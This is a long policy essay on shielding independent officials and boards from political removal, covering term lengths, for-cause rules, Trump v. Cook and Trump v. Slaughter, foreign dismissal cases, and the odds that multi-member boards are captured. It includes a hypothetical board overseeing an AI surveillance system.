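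Governments can also make a post so unpleasant or pointless that its holder leaves. In December 2006 Portugal's energy regulator proposed letting electricity network tariffs rise by up to 16 per cent, and the government capped the increase at 6 per cent. The regulator's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest. Two weeks later the government replaced him with a professor who had served in earlier governments of the same party, as Ennser-Jedenastik recounts in *Credibility vs. Control*. In a gentler case in 2011, Mario Draghi's appointment as president of the European Central Bank left two Italians and no French member on its board, and the French and Italian governments pressed the other Italian, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, to resign. He left about a year and a half before his term ended, and a Frenchman took his seat.

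A president or the Senate can leave a board seat empty without the cooperation of anyone on the board. In late 2015 the Fed had two vacancies. Barack Obama had taken 300 days to nominate someone for one and 419 for the other, and the Senate committee responsible had held no hearing on either nominee. Governors normally hold seven of the twelve votes on the committee that sets interest rates, and the heads of regional Fed banks hold the other five. With two governors missing, each group had five votes, so the delays had given the regional banks more weight. Based on dates from the Congressional Research Service, the board had all seven governors for only about two-fifths of the time between August 1979 and May 2026, and for part of 2018 it had just three.

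A holdover rule like the Fed's prevents some of these gaps by letting a member stay after her term expires until a successor takes office. Senators who block a nominee then keep the previous governor in place instead of creating an empty seat, which changes who gains from a deadlock. But that governor no longer has a secure term, since she must leave as soon as the president and the Senate agree on someone else.

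Some laws let a government name an acting official while it looks for a permanent one. The acting official usually has no fixed term to protect her, and the government may be in no hurry to replace her. In February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. Within days Vought told its staff to stop work. The president can't appoint acting governors at the Fed, so he needs the Senate's consent for every new governor.

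### Party ties and survival in office

Ennser-Jedenastik also measured how party ties affect how long central bank governors stay in office. He used event history models, which estimate the risk of losing a post at each point in time, and controlled for the state of the economy, the governor's age, term limits and the bank's legal independence. Governors with ties to a governing party faced a 50 per cent lower risk of removal than other governors. Ties to an opposition party raised the risk, but only in the first four years.

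According to Central Banking's *Politically-aligned governors more likely to 'survive', research finds*, this study counts both forced resignation and failure to win reappointment as early removal. Part of politically aligned governors' advantage may therefore come from governments reappointing their allies, which is legal.

*Credibility vs. Control* applies the same approach to about 300 heads of 100 regulatory agencies in 16 West European countries between 2000 and 2013. Ennser-Jedenastik used each agency's rules on appointment and dismissal, including the length of the term and whether it was renewable, to score its formal independence. In the simplest model, agency heads with opposition ties had a 54 per cent higher risk of removal than heads with no party ties, but most of that difference disappeared when he controlled for other factors.

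He then let the effect vary with the agency's independence and the time since appointment. At an agency of average independence, opposition ties multiplied the risk by 3.8 after one year, 2.3 after two and 1.7 after three. After about five years he could no longer detect an effect. He found no such effect at highly independent agencies, which suggests that the formal rules protect people whom the government would like to replace.

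This finding rests on small numbers. Three years after appointment, only 15 people with opposition ties worked at agencies where the study could detect a penalty. Greater independence was also associated with a higher overall risk of removal during roughly the first three years, perhaps because powerful agencies attract more attention. The independence score combines several rules, so it can't separate the effect of long terms from that of limits on dismissal.

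Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that the penalty fades because governments learn more about an official and rely less on the party label. If so, three-year renewable terms have a drawback besides being short, because governments decide on renewal while they still rely heavily on the label. Elections matter in poorer countries too. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007), which covers 137 countries from 1970 to 2004, found that governors were more likely to lose their posts around elections and during political instability.

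### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025 wanting lower interest rates. He had appointed two of the seven governors, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, in his first term. A third seat opened in August 2025 when Adriana Kugler, a Joe Biden appointee, resigned with less than six months of her term left.

Trump gave the seat to Stephen Miran, the chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Miran took unpaid leave from that post instead of resigning, so he still had a job under the president to return to when he began voting on interest rates. His Fed term expired in January 2026, and he gave up the White House post in February, but the holdover rule let him remain a governor until May. He voted for easier policy than the majority wanted at all six meetings he attended, and another official joined him only once, according to Hindustan Times'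 *The Democratic surge will cap Trump’s reach at the Fed*. He had only one of twelve votes, so he changed little. Miran may have believed his case for lower rates, but outsiders had no good way to tell while he was on leave from the White House.

Jerome Powell's term as chair ended on 15 May 2026, and Warsh succeeded him a week later. The chair must also be a governor, so Warsh took Miran's seat. Trump therefore got a new chair but no additional appointee on the board.

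He would have gained one if Powell had resigned as a governor, as departing chairs usually do. The last chair before Powell to stay on was Marriner Eccles, who lost the post in 1948 and remained a governor until 1951, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*. Powell said he would stay until an investigation into building work at the Fed's headquarters was "well and truly over", as Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?* reports. He had called the investigation a pretext for influencing interest rates. He likely also didn't want Trump to have another seat to fill, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job*.

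In early November 2026 the board stood as follows:

| Governor | President who made the appointment | Term as governor ends in January |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jerome Powell | Obama | 2028 |
| Christopher Waller | Trump | 2030 |
| Michael Barr | Biden | 2032 |
| Michelle Bowman | Trump | 2034 |
| Philip Jefferson | Biden | 2036 |
| Lisa Cook | Biden | 2038 |
| Kevin Warsh (chair) | Trump | 2040 |

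Trump was one appointment short of a majority. He had tried to dismiss Cook, but the courts had so far kept her in place. Her seat would matter much more than Powell's because her replacement could stay until 2038.

The midterm elections on 3 November then gave Democrats control of the next Senate, so from January they can refuse to confirm Trump's nominees. *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* (Irwin, 2026) suggests that Powell, Barr and Jefferson may now feel freer to leave early, because the Senate would block any replacement who didn't respect the Fed's independence. That reasoning overlooks the possibility that the seats stay empty. If two of the four governors Trump didn't appoint left and weren't replaced, his three appointees would be a majority of the remaining five. They would still have only three votes on interest rates, but the board alone decides bank regulation.

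Appointing a majority of a board's members doesn't guarantee their obedience. In September 2026, four months after Warsh became chair, the Fed raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and Trump blamed the board.

### What long terms cost

Long terms protect good and bad appointees alike. The table below assumes a seven-member board with evenly staggered terms that everyone serves in full. It also assumes that a poor appointee's failings become obvious after two years.

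| Length of term | Seats that a four-year government fills | Years left to serve when a poor appointee's failings become obvious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | All 7, and two or three of them twice | 1 |
| 5 years | 5 or 6 | 3 |
| 8 years | 3 or 4 | 6 |
| 10 years | 2 or 3 | 8 |
| 14 years | 2 | 12 |

With eight-year terms, whether a government gets a majority depends on when it takes office, and with ten-year terms it never gets one. Extending terms from ten years to 14 takes away at most one more seat, but it also keeps each poor appointee in office four years longer. A government that stays in power for eight years is harder to guard against, since it would fill five or six seats under ten-year terms and four even under 14-year terms.

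These figures hold only if members serve their full terms. Ten-year terms served in full would constrain a four-year government more than the Fed's 14-year terms do when governors leave after seven. A legislature choosing a term should therefore ask how long the people it hopes to recruit can serve. A non-renewable ten-year term would also remove the pressure to win reappointment, but some excellent members who would have liked to continue would have to leave.

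A competent member can also fall behind her subject. This is a modest problem in monetary policy, where an economist's training stays useful for decades. It would be more serious on a board that approves updates to an AI system. Someone who began a 14-year term on such a board in 2012 would have joined ten years before ChatGPT's release and would only be leaving this year. A seven-member board with ten-year terms would gain a new member about every 17 months, but at any given time about four of the seven would have served for more than four years.

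## Removal only for cause

Long terms need to be backed by a rule that officials can be removed only for cause, but the phrase "for cause" is less clear than it seems. Donald Trump has been trying to dismiss the Fed governor Lisa Cook since August 2025. Both sides accept that he needs cause, but they have spent more than a year disputing what that means.

A removal rule has to settle five questions:

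- Which grounds count?
- Who decides whether a ground exists?
- What notice and hearing does the official get beforehand?
- Can a court review the decision?
- Who holds the office while the dispute lasts?

### How the protection fails

Suppose the chair of the board in the surveillance example refuses to stop the system from flagging demonstrators' location records, and a minister wants to remove her. If the law allows dismissal for "loss of confidence", the minister doesn't have to prove anything, because his own lack of confidence is the ground. He would have to allege something that may turn out to be false if the law allowed dismissal only on listed grounds, such as serious misconduct, neglect and incapacity.

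The list does little good if the minister alone decides whether she neglected her duties, because he is then both accuser and judge. If a parliamentary committee or a court must also agree, he has to persuade someone who didn't make the accusation.

Without notice and a hearing, the chair learns of the charge when she loses her job. She may have a document that disproves it, but by then the minister has announced the decision and would look foolish reversing it. If no court can review the removal, a minister who ignores the other requirements faces no legal penalty.

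Legislators can easily overlook who holds the office while a court reviews a dismissal. If the chair has to leave at once, the minister can install an acting chair who gets the government's update to the AI system approved within weeks. If the court finds the dismissal unlawful two years later and awards the former chair her lost salary, the government will still have got its update, at a cost of two years' pay.

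### From Myers to Collins

The US Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials, but the only process it provides for removing them is impeachment by Congress. In 1920 Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court held that the law was unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that a president can't carry out the laws alone and so must be able to choose his helpers and remove those he can no longer answer for.

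Nine years later the Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt wanted his own people on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member, over policy differences. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had alleged none of these. The Court ruled against him in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), holding that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its members were not the president's helpers as a postmaster was.

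Congress relied on that ruling for decades when it set up independent agencies. Humphrey died before the ruling, a few months after Roosevelt removed him from office in October 1933, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

The Court later narrowed the exception. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned an agency with a single director, whom the president could remove only on the same three grounds. The Court struck down the protection, partly because one person held so much power without colleagues or a superior. It kept two exceptions, for expert boards like the FTC of 1935 and for certain lower-ranking officials.

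*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same reasoning to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the companies behind much of the American mortgage market. The president could remove its director only "for cause". The Court thought this wording gave less protection than the traditional list, but still struck down the restriction. Presidents have since been able to dismiss the director at will, which later mattered for Lisa Cook.

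### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or misconduct and told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that a body exercises executive power whenever it enforces Congress's laws against private parties. Because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, he argued, the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies for large sums, including $2.5 billion from Amazon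 in 2025. Roberts concluded that the case was not close and that whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* had to be overruled.

He also argued that officials who don't answer to the president still need money and laws from Congress, so insulation may only make them more obedient to legislators. And he argued that if power is spread among people the president can't dismiss, voters don't know whom to blame when somebody uses it badly.

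Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She found no evidence that the Constitution's framers had adopted a general rule of dismissal at will. Roberts relied heavily on a 1789 debate in the first Congress, which ended with Congress acknowledging that the president could remove department heads. Sotomayor argued that the House had discussed whether he had this power at all, but not whether Congress could limit it. She also argued that some early bodies, including a commission that managed the national debt, were at least partly independent. Roberts replied that Congress cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution, and that the president could have dismissed the members of those early bodies too.

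Sotomayor's practical objection is harder to answer. Congress gave these agencies wide powers on the understanding that no single person would control them. The ruling removes the protection against removal but leaves the powers, which in her view produces an executive branch that Congress never meant to create. Roberts answered that the Court normally strikes out only the invalid part of a law, and that anyone who thinks the powers should go too can bring a case. Until someone wins such a case, the president controls agencies with powers that Congress might never have given him.

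### Trump v. Cook

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, the year before she joined the Fed. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that she must resign, and on 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal. No president had tried to dismiss a Fed governor in the central bank's 111 years. Cook sued, and twelve days later a district judge, Jia Cobb, ordered the Fed to let her keep working.

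Under the Federal Reserve Act, a governor serves out her term "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". The Act doesn't define cause or mention a hearing, a court or what happens during a dispute. Roberts, again writing for the majority, therefore had to settle most of these questions in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

Roberts accepted that only the president can remove a governor, short of impeachment. The harder dispute was over what counts as cause. The administration argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, provided it wasn't a mere disagreement about policy. Cook wanted to limit cause to a short list of failings in office, plus ineligibility for the post, so that private conduct before her appointment could never count. Roberts rejected both positions. Cause has to meet a "substantial threshold", which depends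 on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. A court should ask whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants someone more agreeable in her seat. Roberts wrote that if any past mistake were enough, the risk of removal would weigh on governors when they voted.

The majority based the right to a hearing on two rulings, from 1901 and 1903, that treated notice and a hearing as essential for anyone with a protected fixed term. Roberts assumed that Congress knew this when it wrote the Act in 1913. The hearing need not resemble a trial, and an exchange of documents may be enough. But the governor must get some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Trump's post demanding her resignation provided none of these.

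Courts may also review the president's decision, though with some deference, and may keep a governor in office during the lawsuit if her case is strong enough. Otherwise a president could keep her out of office for years without a substantial reason. Roberts wrote that accepting the administration's position on whether courts can review a removal, what grounds justify it, or whether courts can reinstate a governor during the lawsuit would in effect have turned for-cause protection into at-will employment.

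Cook won on the narrow ground that Trump had given her no proper notice or chance to respond. The majority didn't decide whether she had committed fraud or whether the alleged conduct would justify dismissal, and it confirmed in a footnote that Trump may try again to remove her.

Four justices dissented in three separate opinions. Clarence Thomas pointed out that the Act does not mention a hearing, although other laws of the period expressly required one. He thought that deceit over a mortgage would be grounds to dismiss a bank's loan officer, let alone someone who regulates banks. He also noted that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer. He alone argued that the protection is unconstitutional. The majority had treated the Fed as a successor to the early national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Thomas replied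 that those banks regulated nobody, whereas the Fed can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules.

Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, objected that the Court had left an urgent request pending for more than 280 days and then settled questions that the lower courts had barely examined. He would have issued a short ruling for Trump in the autumn of 2025, because he thought the district judge was wrong to hold that only conduct in office can count as cause and to treat Cook's post as her property. The other questions could then have gone back to the lower courts.

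Amy Coney Barrett asked how history could support a categorical rule in one case and, on the same day, an exception to it in another. The administration hadn't challenged the constitutionality of Cook's protection, so she thought the Court shouldn't be settling the point in a few paragraphs.

Her question deserves a better answer than the majority gave. In a concurring opinion, Brett Kavanaugh tried to answer it by arguing that leaving the matter open might have led to the immediate dismissal of several governors and turmoil in the markets. That explains why the Court wanted to decide quickly, but it doesn't show that the Fed's board resembles a bank of 1791. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so the exception has narrow support. Thomas has a fair point about the text, since a sentence or two in the Act about hearings and reinstatement would have settled much of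 what the justices spent nine months on.

### What the rulings leave open

In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that the Court was not deciding the fate of officials who weren't before it. That leaves the position of several groups uncertain, including inferior officers, who work under someone whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court upheld protection for one of them, a prosecutor who investigated senior members of the government, and *Seila Law* preserved an exception for inferior officers with limited duties and no power to make policy. That exception survives for now because the FTC's commissioners were at the top of their agency. But Roberts also wrote that everyone within the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will, and later administrations will probably argue that this phrase covers lower-ranking officials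 too.

Most government employees are civil servants who carry out decisions and have no significant legal authority of their own. Statutes have long protected them from dismissal without good reason, and even in *Myers*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could restrict how department heads dismiss the people they appoint. The engineers who hold the passwords to a public AI system would usually belong to this group, so their protection from dismissal may matter as much as the board's.

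Roberts also distinguished enforcing the law from gathering information for Congress, a distinction that may affect the legal form an American operating body could take. He left open the question of judges on specialised courts, such as the Tax Court.

The Fed's exception has limits too. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) lists the constitutionality of the governors' protection among the Court's holdings. The majority upheld it for the Fed's present structure and enforcement powers, but warned in a footnote that it was not approving new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Congress could therefore endanger the Fed's independence by giving it such powers. Barrett asked whether all the Fed's existing powers have that connection and, if not, whether they survive merely because they are old. The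 majority did not answer. The distinction Andrew Bailey drew, for economic reasons, between setting interest rates and supervising banks may therefore become constitutionally important in the United States.

### Lisa Cook since the ruling

Trump responded to the ruling by promising "appropriate action immediately", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. By early August the White House had demanded that Cook respond to the allegations, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026).

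On 7 October Trump signed a memorandum setting up a "committee of inquiry" to investigate Cook and advise him whether there was cause to remove her. The committee planned a closed four-hour hearing at the White House on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Roberts had mentioned that President William Howard Taft convened a committee of inquiry before dismissing two customs officials, as an example of a more formal procedure than the law requires.

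The committee's members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, his choice to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary. Cook's lawyers at first welcomed the chance to present the facts. In mid-November they announced that she would not attend, because the panel seemed to be a cover for a decision Trump had already made. The White House had warned that it might draw "adverse inferences", or treat her absence as evidence against her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, gives 14 December as the new date. It also reports that her lawyer set two conditions for attending, that an economic adviser leave the panel and that the government change its rules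 on disclosing evidence.

The refusal is risky because the Supreme Court required notice and an opportunity to respond but did not expressly require an impartial panel. If Trump dismisses her after the hearing, he can argue that he offered everything she lacked in 2025. Her lawyers can answer that a hearing before the president's own staff is not a real opportunity to respond. The case is back with Judge Cobb, who would probably also have to decide whether the alleged conduct is serious enough to justify removal.

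Meanwhile, Cook still votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee. The Straits Times reported in October that she had always voted with the majority. On 28 October, with the White House inquiry under way, she and one colleague voted to raise interest rates, while the other ten members voted to leave them unchanged. In November she again argued publicly for higher rates. Her October vote was the opposite of what the president wanted, though one vote can't prove that she feels no pressure.

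### Accusation as a way round the rule

A government that can't dismiss an official over policy has a reason to look for misconduct. It has access to tax returns, expense claims and property records, and most people's paperwork contains an error. Even a true charge can be a pretext if nobody would have searched the official's files had they voted as the government wanted.

No court has tested the facts in Cook's case, and the justices didn't have the mortgage documents. According to Thomas's dissent, she took out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan in June 2021 and promised to make it her principal residence for at least a year. Fourteen days later she made the same promise when she took out a $540,000 mortgage on a property in Georgia. Lenders often charge less for a principal residence. Thomas noted that Cook had presented no evidence that the allegations were false. She denies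 fraud, and Reuters reported in September 2025 that a lender's earlier estimate described the Georgia property as a holiday home, which would be evidence that she didn't intend to deceive.

The accusation came from Pulte, who had made similar allegations against Letitia James, New York's attorney general, and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, both prominent opponents of Trump. Pulte's own post lost its protection in *Collins*, so the president can dismiss him at any time, yet he supplied the grounds for dismissing a protected official. That doesn't make the accusation false, but a legislature that protects one office should consider who controls the records and investigators that could be used against that office.

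The criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, could put pressure on him without removing him from office. In January 2026 the Justice Department served the Fed with subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence, and threatened Powell with charges over his Senate testimony about the renovation of the Fed's headquarters. The Federal Reserve Act doesn't protect officials from this. Even if an investigation never reaches trial, it can disrupt an official's sleep, use up their money and damage their reputation, and every colleague who votes the same way can see this happen.

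The department later dropped the investigation. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that examines Fed nominees, had vowed to oppose every nominee until the matter was resolved, and his party's majority on the committee was too small to approve one without him. Arnaud (2026), in *Letters to the Editor*, credits a threat of this kind with ending the investigation. He is a newspaper reader giving his opinion, so this is weak evidence about the department's motives, but his explanation is plausible because Trump needed the Senate's consent to install a new chair. If Arnaud is right, the Senate's power over appointments protected Powell, and the removal rule played no part.

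Complete immunity from investigation would be a poor remedy, since some officials take bribes. A legislature could instead give such cases to a prosecutor whom the government can't instruct. It could also exclude conduct that the appointers knew about when they chose the official, and set a deadline after which old allegations no longer count. For the remaining allegations, Roberts's test of whether the conduct is serious and connected with the job seems sensible, but a judge has to apply it early enough to affect the outcome.

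### Dismissals in Turkey and Argentina

Turkey shows what happens when none of the five questions has a strong answer. Its central bank law had long limited the grounds for removing a governor. When the country moved to a presidential system in 2018, new decrees gave the president wide power to appoint and dismiss senior officials. In July 2019 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used this power to dismiss Murat Çetinkaya, whose term had about nine months left. Erdoğan told members of his party that the governor had not followed instructions on interest rates. Çetinkaya's successor, Murat Uysal, cut the main rate from 24 per cent to 8.25 per cent by the following May. Erdoğan dismissed Uysal in November 2020, after the currency fell steeply.

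The next governor, Naci Ağbal, raised the rate to 19 per cent in March 2021 and lost his job two days later. The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets reopened. His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate to 14 per cent over the four months from September, while prices were already rising fast. Official inflation reached 36 per cent that December and peaked above 85 per cent in October 2022. Energy prices and the aftermath of the pandemic pushed up inflation almost everywhere in those years, but few countries had inflation this high. Each new governor knew that he could be dismissed immediately and without any evidence against him.

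Argentina had better rules on paper. Its central bank's charter allowed the president to remove the bank's head for misconduct or neglect after hearing the opinion of a committee of Congress. In December 2009 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ordered the bank to hand over about $6.6 billion of its reserves to pay government debts, and the bank's head, Martín Redrado, held back the money. In January 2010 she dismissed him by emergency decree without waiting for the committee. A federal judge reinstated him the next day and froze the transfer.

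The protection lasted about two weeks. Later in January, after an appeals court ruled on the case, police stopped Redrado from entering the building, and he resigned on 29 January. The committee then advised removing him. In March, with a new head at the bank, the government issued fresh decrees and took the reserves. By acting quickly, the judge had made the dispute public and delayed the transfer by two months, but the rule gave the committee only an advisory role, and the president had the votes and was willing to wait.

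### The Latvian and Hungarian rulings

An official dismissed by a European Union country may be able to appeal beyond that country's courts. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe. It released him on conditions that included a ban on acting as governor. He and the European Central Bank, on whose governing council he sat, challenged the ban at the EU Court of Justice.

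The statute of the European System of Central Banks lets a country dismiss its central bank governor only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or has committed serious misconduct. Latvia argued that temporarily banning its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office was not a dismissal. The European Court of Justice disagreed in February 2019, because a government could otherwise avoid the rule by imposing one suspension after another. The court accepted that a country may suspend a governor during a criminal investigation, but required evidence that gave sufficient grounds to suspect serious misconduct. Latvia hadn't supplied it, so the court annulled the ban, and Rimšēvičs served out the last months of his term.

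In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison. The EU judges had never held that he was innocent. Requiring evidence first can keep a guilty official in office, as their ruling did. Latvia could have avoided that by showing the judges enough of what its investigators knew.

Hungary removed its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, without accusing him of anything. His six-year term ran until September 2014, but on 1 January 2012 the government replaced his office with a new authority and appointed someone else to lead it. Hungary argued that it was free to reorganise its institutions. In April 2014 the EU Court of Justice agreed that a country may change the form of its data protection authority, but held that it must still let the commissioner finish his term. The judges reasoned that if a government could end terms early by reorganising,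 commissioners might start to obey it to avoid removal. Jóri received compensation and his successor stayed. A removal rule therefore also needs a clause on abolition, requiring any law that abolishes or reorganises the body either to keep its current members or to take effect when their terms end.

### Time and possession

The following table compares how quickly courts ruled for six of these officials and who held the office meanwhile.

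| Official | Time until a court first ruled for the official | Position during the dispute | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| William Humphrey (1933) | About 20 months | Out of office until his death | His estate won unpaid salary |
| Martín Redrado (2010) | 1 day | In office for about two weeks, then shut out | Resigned |
| András Jóri (2012) | 27 months | Replaced | Won the ruling but not the job |
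| Ilmārs Rimšēvičs (2018) | 12 months | Suspended | Returned to office |
| Rebecca Slaughter (2025) | 4 months | Out of office for nearly all of it | Lost |
| Lisa Cook (2025) | 15 days | In office | Undecided |

Humphrey and Jóri had the law on their side, but their governments still replaced them. Cook has not yet shown that Trump lacks cause, but she still votes. Who holds the office during the dispute seems to affect a body's decisions more than the eventual judgment does. Six cases from very different courts and governments can't prove a general rule, but the mechanism is simple. An acting successor can make decisions within a month that a later award of salary won't reverse.

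Redrado's case shows that a quick court order lasts only as long as the government obeys it or a higher court supports it. An outside body with the power to decide would have helped him more than a committee that could only give advice. Rimšēvičs returned to office because judges outside his country demanded evidence for the suspension and had the power to annul it. The wording of the grounds for removal was decisive less often. The "serious misconduct" standard protected Rimšēvičs because independent judges applied it, while Turkey's narrower rules stopped protecting governors as soon as the president could replace them by decree.

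In the surveillance example, the law could let the minister accuse the chair but require a court to decide whether to remove her. She would stay in post until the court ruled, unless it suspended her because it found strong evidence that she was likely to misuse the system. Her seat would then stay empty, and the remaining board members would vote on updates without a substitute chosen by the minister. This process would delay a minister with an honest case by a few weeks, and it would give a minister who only wanted a different vote much less reason to accuse the chair.

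## Boards with several members

If a court suspends the chair in the surveillance example, her colleagues can keep voting, whereas a body with a single head would have nobody left to vote.

An outsider who wants to steer a board has to win over a majority, and any member he approaches may report the attempt. If members also vote by name and publish their reasons, legislators and journalists can learn from a dissent that there was a dispute and what it was about. That is how the public knows of Lisa Cook's vote for higher interest rates in October. A sole director who gives way in private leaves no such record. The seats on a board can also come from different appointers, and the law can limit how many of them one party holds.

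Different people choose different members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. The president and the Senate choose the seven governors, but not the five heads of regional Fed banks who vote with them. Each regional bank has nine directors, and the six who don't represent commercial banks choose its head for five years. The head of the New York bank always votes, and the other eleven take turns filling the remaining four voting seats.

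The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee is less independent of the president than it looks. The seven governors, whom the president nominates, can outvote the five voting regional heads and must approve every regional head's appointment. All twelve regional heads' terms end on the last day of February in years ending in 1 and 6. Four like-minded governors in office in early 2031 could block the reappointment of every regional head who had disagreed with them.

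### The chance of capturing a majority

Suppose an outside group has a 20 per cent chance of capturing any one person, and that capturing one board member makes it neither easier nor harder to capture another. The group then controls a body with a single head 20 per cent of the time. For a board of seven, the chance that it captures exactly k members is

P(k) = C(7, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of seven. There are 35 ways to pick four, so the chance of exactly four is 35 × 0.0016 × 0.512, or about 2.9 per cent. Adding the chances of five, six and seven gives 3.3 per cent, about a sixth of the figure for a single head.

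A law can require more than a bare majority, but a higher threshold also makes it easier to block decisions:

| Votes needed to act | Chance that the group can force a decision | Chance that the group can block a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 42.3% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 79.0% |

If a seven-member board needs five votes to act, three captured members can block any decision. Whether the five-vote rule is worth that risk depends on what happens when the board does nothing. In the surveillance example, the government needs five votes to stop the system from flagging demonstrators' location records. But a police force that has found a kind of unlawful request the system misses only needs the board to leave the system unchanged, which three captured members can ensure.

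A board also helps only if its members are fairly hard to capture. If the group had a 60 per cent chance of capturing each member, it would have a 71 per cent chance of capturing a majority of the seven, so a single head would be safer.

### One threat that reaches every member

The figures assume that members give in to pressure independently of one another, but often they don't. A threat to abolish the body, or to investigate anyone who votes the wrong way, puts pressure on all seven members at once.

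Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared threat that works on every member. To keep each member's overall risk at 20 per cent, the chance of capturing her separately when there is no such threat must be about 11 per cent. The group now controls a majority 10.4 per cent of the time, three times as often as before. Requiring five votes lowers this only to 10.0 per cent. If shared threats are the only danger, the group gets its way 20 per cent of the time under any threshold, the same as with a single head.

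A board with several members gives less protection when one person appoints them. A president who picks four members for their known opinions doesn't need to win them over afterwards. In October 2021, Turkey's President Erdoğan, who also dismissed governors of the central bank, removed three members of its rate-setting committee in one overnight decree. A week later the committee cut its main rate by two percentage points.

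Legislators can therefore gain more by separating the members' appointers, budgets and career prospects than by adding seats or raising the threshold.

### Experiments on group decisions

Boards might also make better decisions than individuals, apart from any effect on capture. Alan Blinder left his post as vice chair of the Fed believing that committees were slow. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested this belief by having 100 Princeton students run a simulated economy, first alone and then in groups of five.

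The students set an interest rate for 20 imaginary quarters. At a random moment in the first ten, a lasting change in government spending pushed unemployment up or down, and random noise made the change hard to spot. Students lost points for missing unemployment and inflation targets, and earned money according to their scores. Groups averaged 88.3 out of 100 and individuals 85.3. Groups also moved the interest rate in the wrong direction less often at first, in 9.5 per cent of games compared with 15.7 per cent for individuals. Groups needed no more quarters of data than individuals before acting, although Blinder and Morgan didn't time the discussions. In a second experiment, in which students guessed how the mix of coloured balls in an urn had changed, groups outscored individuals by a similar margin.

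Two later experiments also found that groups did better than individuals. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees versus individuals*, tested students at the London School of Economics. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the experiment with 252 Berkeley students, and groups scored 86.6 against 81.1 for individuals. After allowing for ability, groups of eight scored only 1.3 points higher than groups of four, a difference that may be due to chance.

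This is good evidence that groups can be more accurate, but not much evidence about capture, since the students all wanted the same result and nobody paid them to get it wrong. At Princeton, groups that needed unanimity scored about the same as those that needed a majority, 88.6 and 88.0. The rule made so little difference because, as Blinder and Morgan saw in the urn game, once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along at once. If real boards behave this way, two honest members may go along with three captured members who speak first, and a five-vote threshold will protect less than calculated.

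A board could ask its members to write down their views before they meet. It should still let them talk, because the London researchers attributed a significant part of the groups' advantage to sharing information and watching how others voted.

### Party-balance rules

Many American boards have a party-balance rule, which usually limits any one party to a bare majority of seats, such as three of five. Critics have long suspected that presidents evade these rules by choosing members of the other party who secretly agree with them. A 1976 report for a Senate committee criticized presidents of both parties for doing this.

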